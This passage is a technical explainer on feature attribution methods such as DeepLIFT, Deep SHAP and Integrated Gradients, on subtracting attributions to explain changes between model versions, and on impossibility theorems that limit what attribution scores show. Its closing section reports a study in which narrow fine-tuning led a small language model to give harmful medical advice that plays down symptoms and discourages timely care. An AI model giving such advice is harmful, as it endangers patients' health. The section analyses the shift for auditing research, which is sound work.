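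A tiny change in the raw score restores the sum but makes the attribution scores worse. If the first raw score had risen by 0.001, its multiplier would be about −380. Two inputs that pushed that raw score up by 5 and down by 4.999 would then get attribution scores of about −1,900 and +1,900, to explain a fall of 0.38. We could learn very little about the patient from differences between such scores. Explaining raw scores, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem.

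Captum can optionally return a convergence delta, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output from the baseline. If both states use the same network and baseline, subtracting the earlier delta from the later one gives the gap between the sum of the score differences and the change in output between the two states.

SHAP's deep-learning explainer has a similar check, `check_additivity`, which is on by default. It checks one explanation at a time, not the change between two. According to SHAP's release notes, a fix in March 2025 corrected tolerances that were too tight. The explainer has also added support for PyTorch layers one at a time, including the SELU activation function in 2024 and flattening layers in October 2025.

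As with Tree SHAP, an analyst has to recompute stored scores after the library changes its rules. If a monitor stored the toy model's earlier scores, 3 and 6, when the software used ordinary gradients, and computed the later scores, 3 and 5, with the symmetric rule, the differences would be −3, −3 and +5. They add up to −1, although the output rose by 2.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP runs DeepLIFT with each of many background inputs as the baseline and averages the scores. Lundberg and Lee's original version used one baseline, the average input. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* shows that averaging the scores over many baselines is the right way to approximate marginal Shapley values. The two versions give the same scores for a model that is linear in its inputs.

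The paper illustrates the difference with a network that classifies small photographs. With an all-black baseline, black pixels get almost no credit, even in pictures of black objects, because a pixel that equals its baseline contributes nothing. With 1,000 random training images as baselines, dark pixels get a substantial share of the credit.

A single baseline can hide a patient's readings in the same way. If the baseline heart rate is 80 and the patient's is also 80, DeepLIFT gives that reading an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. A varied background usually gives it a nonzero attribution.

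Deep SHAP keeps DeepLIFT's completeness and its linearity for networks placed side by side, because averaging over the background preserves both. Its explanations can be subtracted only if the background meets the same conditions as for marginal Shapley values.

Averaging does not remove the dependence on layout. In the example of two equivalent networks, suppose the background contains (0, 0) and (2, 0). Against (2, 0), both networks give scores of 1 and −1. The averages are 1.25 and −0.75 for the first network and 1.5 and −1 for the second, so the spurious change only shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25.

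The paper also extends the Rescale rule to a series of models in which one model's output is an input to the next. In its example, a bank's model uses a credit score that another company computes. The bank calculates the score's attribution in its own model and sends it to the company, which divides it among the inputs to the scoring model. Neither has to reveal its model, but they must use a consistent set of baselines.

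Suppose a hospital predicts sepsis risk partly from an outside supplier's kidney-risk score. If the score is 0.2 above its baseline and contributes 0.1 to the sepsis risk, its multiplier is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If two blood tests contributed 0.15 and 0.05 to the kidney score, multiplying by 0.5 gives their contributions to the sepsis risk, 0.075 and 0.025.

The paper proves that the attributions at every stage of such a series add up to the final output minus its value on the baseline. The proof starts at the last model and works backwards, as in DeepLIFT. The theorem assumes only that the method used for each model is complete, but the proof also needs each method to give zero credit to an input that equals its baseline. When an intermediate score equals its baseline, the rule replaces the division by zero with zero, so any credit assigned to that score would be lost. The methods the paper uses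 all meet this requirement: DeepLIFT for neural networks, interventional Tree SHAP for trees and exact Shapley values for linear models.

The theorem guarantees the sum of the scores, but the individual scores are only approximate Shapley values unless every model in the series is linear. The paper acknowledges that Deep SHAP is not guaranteed to be implementation invariant. It suggests using the method for debugging or for finding results that deserve closer study, and considering exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions.

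The paper's recommendation to compare people with others of a similar age and sex suits subtraction better. Explaining a 74-year-old man's predicted mortality against older men instead of the general population removed the influence of sex, reduced that of age and greatly increased that of physical activity. A patient's age and sex normally stay the same during a hospital stay, so a monitor can use the same background for every hour. A background chosen by current blood pressure could change overnight, and the base values would then no longer cancel.

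## What an exact sum does not establish

Subtracted scores can match the attribution of g and add up exactly to the change in output without letting an analyst predict how either model would treat a slightly different patient. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this kind of limit for single outputs in impossibility theorems posted in 2022 and published in 2024 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The theorems cover complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are also the methods best suited to subtraction.

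### The impossibility theorems

Suppose a user sees the attribution for one patient and wants to know whether a higher lactate reading would raise the predicted risk. Any rule for answering yes or no from the scores has two success rates, one for models where the true answer is yes and one for models where it is no. Tossing a coin gives rates that add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

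A model that adds up a separate function of each feature is enough to see why. Their narrow form of linearity makes a feature's score depend only on that feature's own function. Completeness then sets the score to the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, and the function can take any shape elsewhere. Suppose lactate is 3 and its baseline is 0. These three functions all return 0 at the baseline:

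| Effect of lactate on the output | At 2 | At 3 (the patient) | At 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Rises to 4, then falls | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rises to 3, then stays flat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A small network can compute any of the three functions. The second, for example, is 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 2). Any rule that uses only the score must give the same answer for all three, although a higher lactate reading raises the output in the first case, lowers it in the second and leaves it unchanged in the third.

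A feature can also score zero and still affect the output. If the output rises to 1.5 as lactate increases, then falls back to 0 at the patient's reading, lactate scores zero, but a further increase of 1 in lactate lowers the output by 1. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of features that are relevant to the prediction but have SHAP scores of exactly zero.

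Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to two practical tasks besides describing local behaviour. One is recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would get a person a better decision. The other is detecting spurious features, which the model uses but shouldn't. The theorems show that models with the same scores can behave differently, but not that trained models often do. The evidence about trained models comes from the experiments, in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing on both tasks.

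### From single outputs to changes

The difference function g has inputs and an output, and its attribution is complete and linear if the method is. The theorems therefore apply to change attributions if the class of possible difference functions is rich enough.

The difference between two versions of a model can be any of the three functions in the table, because whatever the old version f_A computes, a somewhat larger network can compute f_A plus that function. The change attribution gives lactate a score of 3 in each case. An engineer could not tell from that score whether the update had made the model respond more strongly to rising lactate, less strongly, or exactly as before.

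Two time steps leave less freedom, because both terms of g use the same model. Suppose that model is p(a) + q(b), where a is the older reading and b the newer one. On the series 1, 3, 2 with a zero baseline, the change attribution is

- −[p(1) − p(0)] for the measurement 1,
- [p(3) − p(0)] − [q(3) − q(0)] for the measurement 3,
- q(2) − q(0) for the measurement 2.

These scores depend only on q's values at 0, 2 and 3. Changing q's shape on either side of 2 while keeping those values fixed leaves all three scores and their total unchanged, but it can reverse how g responds to a slightly higher newest reading. So even for a single model, the scores don't determine the direction of that response.

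In a model without interactions, a lactate score of 3 means that replacing the patient's lactate with the baseline value would reduce the change by 3. The score does not reliably predict what a smaller or different intervention would do.

A nonzero score also does not mean that a feature carries information about the patient's condition. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients give nonzero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model cancel noise in another input. Suppose one sensor measures a patient's temperature plus drift in the equipment, a second measures only the drift, and the model subtracts the second from the first. If the drift grows by 2, the first sensor's total score rises by 2 and the second's falls by 2. These changes correctly add up to zero, but a clinician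 could easily mistake them for two changes in the patient's condition that happened to offset each other.

### When the analyst knows the model is simple

The impossibility results depend on how much the user already knows about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) includes that knowledge in its definition of an informative explanation. The definition starts with every function in a known class that gives the observed prediction, then keeps only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, on a large enough random sample of other inputs, it has some chance of ruling out predictions that were possible before.

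By this definition, marginal SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A patient's scores depend on the tree's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that patient. A deep tree can place each record from a finite sample in a leaf small enough to contain no such inputs. The tree's predictions on the sample can then be anything without changing the patient's scores. This holds even for models that sum a separate tree for each feature, although SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to those models exactly.

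Günther and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of inputs, so collecting more explanations doesn't help. Subtracting them doesn't help either, because the difference between two attributions can't contain information that the pair lacks. Their theorem assumes randomly drawn inputs, whereas a monitor's windows overlap. But the proof changes the tree only in tiny regions around other records, so the result should also hold for overlapping windows.

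SHAP becomes informative once the tree's depth has a known limit. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, so if it returns different values for 64 inputs, it has no leaves left for adjusting the scores. Günther and colleagues find a similar divide for gradients, which are informative if their size and rate of change are both limited. They recommend telling users about the model's complexity along with the explanation. They also stress that being informative is a minimum requirement and doesn't make an explanation useful.

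For change attributions, the relevant complexity is that of g, which can be much simpler than either model. If an update to a boosted model adds one tree of depth 3, g has at most eight distinct values, even if the full model contains hundreds of trees. An analyst who knows this can learn something from the change attribution that neither version's own attribution would show. When a complicated model is retrained from scratch, g is usually complicated too.

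### Narrower questions and direct tests

Some useful questions have provable answers, such as when SHAP scores justify dropping a feature from a model, which Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) study in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Researchers often average the absolute scores over a dataset and discard features with low averages. This can discard a feature that affects the output, even if the feature's score is zero for every record that can occur. In one counterexample, all the data lie on a ring and the output varies with the first feature, yet that feature's score is zero everywhere on the ring. SHAP also evaluates the model on combinations of values outside the ring, and the outputs there can hide the dependence.

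Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's marginal SHAP score is zero for every combination of values the features can take separately if and only if the function doesn't depend on that feature over those combinations. An analyst can sample these combinations by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores. A related guarantee covers scores that are small on average, and it holds for Kernel SHAP even when Kernel SHAP approximates the true Shapley values poorly.

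The theorem applies to any measurable function, including the difference between two model versions. If the difference between the two versions' scores for blood pressure is zero on all these combinations, the update changed the output by an amount that doesn't depend on blood pressure. A single patient's scores could support only a much weaker conclusion. The analyst has to keep the signs of the scores until after subtracting.

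In response to their theorems, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the task first and then querying the model. To find out whether the update changed the response to rising lactate, an engineer can run both versions at lactate readings of 3 and 4. Those four runs distinguish all three functions in the table. If the question covers a range of similar patients, random sampling works well. If the conclusion fails for 5% of them, the chance of missing every exception in 59 random tests is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Each test takes two runs per version, so 59 tests take 236 model runs, which is comparable to computing Integrated Gradients for both versions with 100 points each.

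Attributions can still help an analyst choose which of 1,536 readings to test first. Günther and colleagues likewise consider them reasonable heuristics for exploring data and debugging code. They are more concerned about medical and legal uses, where people expect reliable conclusions about how the model behaves on other inputs.

Another impossibility result limits comparisons between retrained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Completeness here is a property of the ranking and is unrelated to a sum. The paper calls its result complementary to that of Bilodeau and colleagues, since the constraint comes from correlations in the data rather than from linearity. If two blood tests are nearly interchangeable, retraining may shift a model's reliance from one to the other. Subtracting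 the scores would measure that shift accurately, but the shift might be only an accident of training.

### Whether completeness is worth wanting

Some researchers doubt that attribution scores should have to add up to a fixed total. They argue that when features interact, there may be no sensible way to divide the output among them, and that requiring a total only hides this. Defenders of the requirement answer that scores with no fixed total aren't properly normalised, so it is unclear in what sense they attribute anything.

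In the toy model, occlusion credits each reading with the whole product ab. The scores therefore do not add up to the total, but each one correctly predicts what happens when that reading alone goes to zero. Complete scores are better for dividing up a total, but they predict the effect of removing one reading less well than occlusion scores do.

Completeness is also weak evidence about any particular model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the completeness of Integrated Gradients is a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a dataset or an architecture. The attributions would add up to the correct total even if the model were badly trained.

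Haddad, Barkan and colleagues go further in *Soft Local Completeness* and argue that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Several well-regarded methods lack it and still do well in tests. Almost any set of scores can be made complete by multiplying them all by the same factor, even a map that gives every pixel the same score. This also works for explaining a change. If each of the toy model's three measurements gets a score of 2/3, the scores add up exactly to the rise of 2.

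Their alternative is to apply the requirement to many parts of the input. They hide part of an image behind black pixels and compare the model's response with the sum of the scores for the pixels still visible. In their illustration, a classifier's response to a picture of an owl stays at 0.8 under three masks. If no score is negative and the visible pixels' scores must add up to 0.8 in the full image and each masked version, only pixels visible in all four can have nonzero scores. Those pixels form a central stripe that contains the owl.

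In general, no set of scores can satisfy all these conditions. On the toy model's earlier window, where a = 1 and b = 3, the output is 0 with a alone, 3 with b alone and 6 with both. The scores would have to be 0 and 3 but add up to 6. Haddad and colleagues therefore minimise the squared gaps, dividing each by the number of visible features. They also add terms such as one that favours smooth maps. They report state-of-the-art results for image classifiers on several benchmarks.

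The best fit that uses each of the three combinations once, without the extra terms, gives a and b values of 0.75 and 3.75 for the earlier window and 1.5 and 3.5 for the later one. Subtracting these by measurement gives −0.75, −2.25 and +3.5, which add up to 0.5, although the output rose by 2. In soft local completeness, an exact total is only one target among many, whereas Kernel SHAP enforces it.

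This basic fit is linear in the model if the masks stay the same, so subtracting its scores for two versions could still explain g. Comparing time steps is less safe, because the fit can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. If a model multiplies two readings, both equal to 1, and ignores a third, fitting all seven combinations gives the ignored reading a score of about −0.06. The smoothness term also breaks linearity if it penalises absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The method may produce better maps of single images, but it lacks the guarantees that make stored scores reusable.

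### Explaining a change between two language models

Kim and colleagues asked whether the subtracted scores equal the attribution of the change. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and their co-authors argue that even a valid comparison doesn't explain why an intervention such as fine-tuning made the new model behave differently. In their framework, an explainer takes the old model, the new model and the intervention as inputs. Subtracting attributions is its simplest form, but they want further evidence that a difference matters to the behaviour, that it comes from this intervention and not from general drift, and that reversing it changes the behaviour back.

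Their experiment uses a version of Qwen2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers. Fine-tuning on a narrow text dataset had made it give harmful medical advice, such as playing down symptoms and discouraging timely care. They compared the original and fine-tuned models on 15 prompts asking for medical advice.

For each prompt, Integrated Gradients scored how much each prompt token contributed to the total log-likelihood of the original model's response, under both the original and the fine-tuned model. The baseline set the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model, to zero. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's gave one number per token. In the example shown, the fine-tuned model gives more weight to tokens such as "mild" and "headache".

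Both models receive the same prompt and are scored on the same response, so linearity supports the subtraction. But fine-tuning can also change the log-likelihood at the zero baseline. Unless that change is included, the token differences may not add up to the change on the real prompt.

The scores explain the original model's response, so a positive difference for "mild" means that the token supports that response more after fine-tuning than before. It does not show that the token pushes the fine-tuned model towards harmful advice. Repeating the calculation on the fine-tuned model's own response would test that more directly.

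The researchers then compared the models' internal representations layer by layer, using a similarity measure called CKA. The early layers had barely changed, while the last three differed noticeably, and the third-to-last differed most. Because this comparison is only correlational, they then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one model into another while the second model runs. At every step of writing a response, they replaced the output of the fine-tuned model's third-to-last layer with the original model's. The responses became more similar in meaning to those of the original model.

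The subtracted token scores concern a fixed response and don't identify where in the network the change arises, whereas patching alters the computation and shows what the model then writes. But the patching result is weaker evidence for that particular layer than it may seem. If the patch covers every token position, the original model computes the first 22 layers and the fine-tuned model only the last two, so we would expect the responses to move towards the original's. The test suggests that much of the relevant change arises before the last two layers, but narrowing it down further would require patching other layers too.

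They also trained a simple classifier, using 400 prompts, to distinguish the two models' responses based on the representations at that layer, and it was more than 95% accurate. Pushing the fine-tuned model's representations away from the harmful side as it wrote turned one clearly unsafe answer into a more reasonable one. This shows that intervening at that layer can influence the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning caused the harm there.

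Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that testing behaviour is not enough, because tests reveal a harmful shift only after it has happened and give little guidance on preventing the next one. But for checking a specific claim about the tokens, it is still better to query the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise. If "mild" matters more after fine-tuning, replacing it with "severe" should affect the original and fine-tuned models' answers differently, and an auditor can try that on many prompts.

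To find out whether the harmful training data caused the difference, an auditor needs a control, which the proposed framework also calls for. The auditor could fine-tune the original model on harmless medical text of the same length and subtract the scores in the same way. If "mild" and "headache" gained as much weight, the harmful data would be a poor explanation for the shift.
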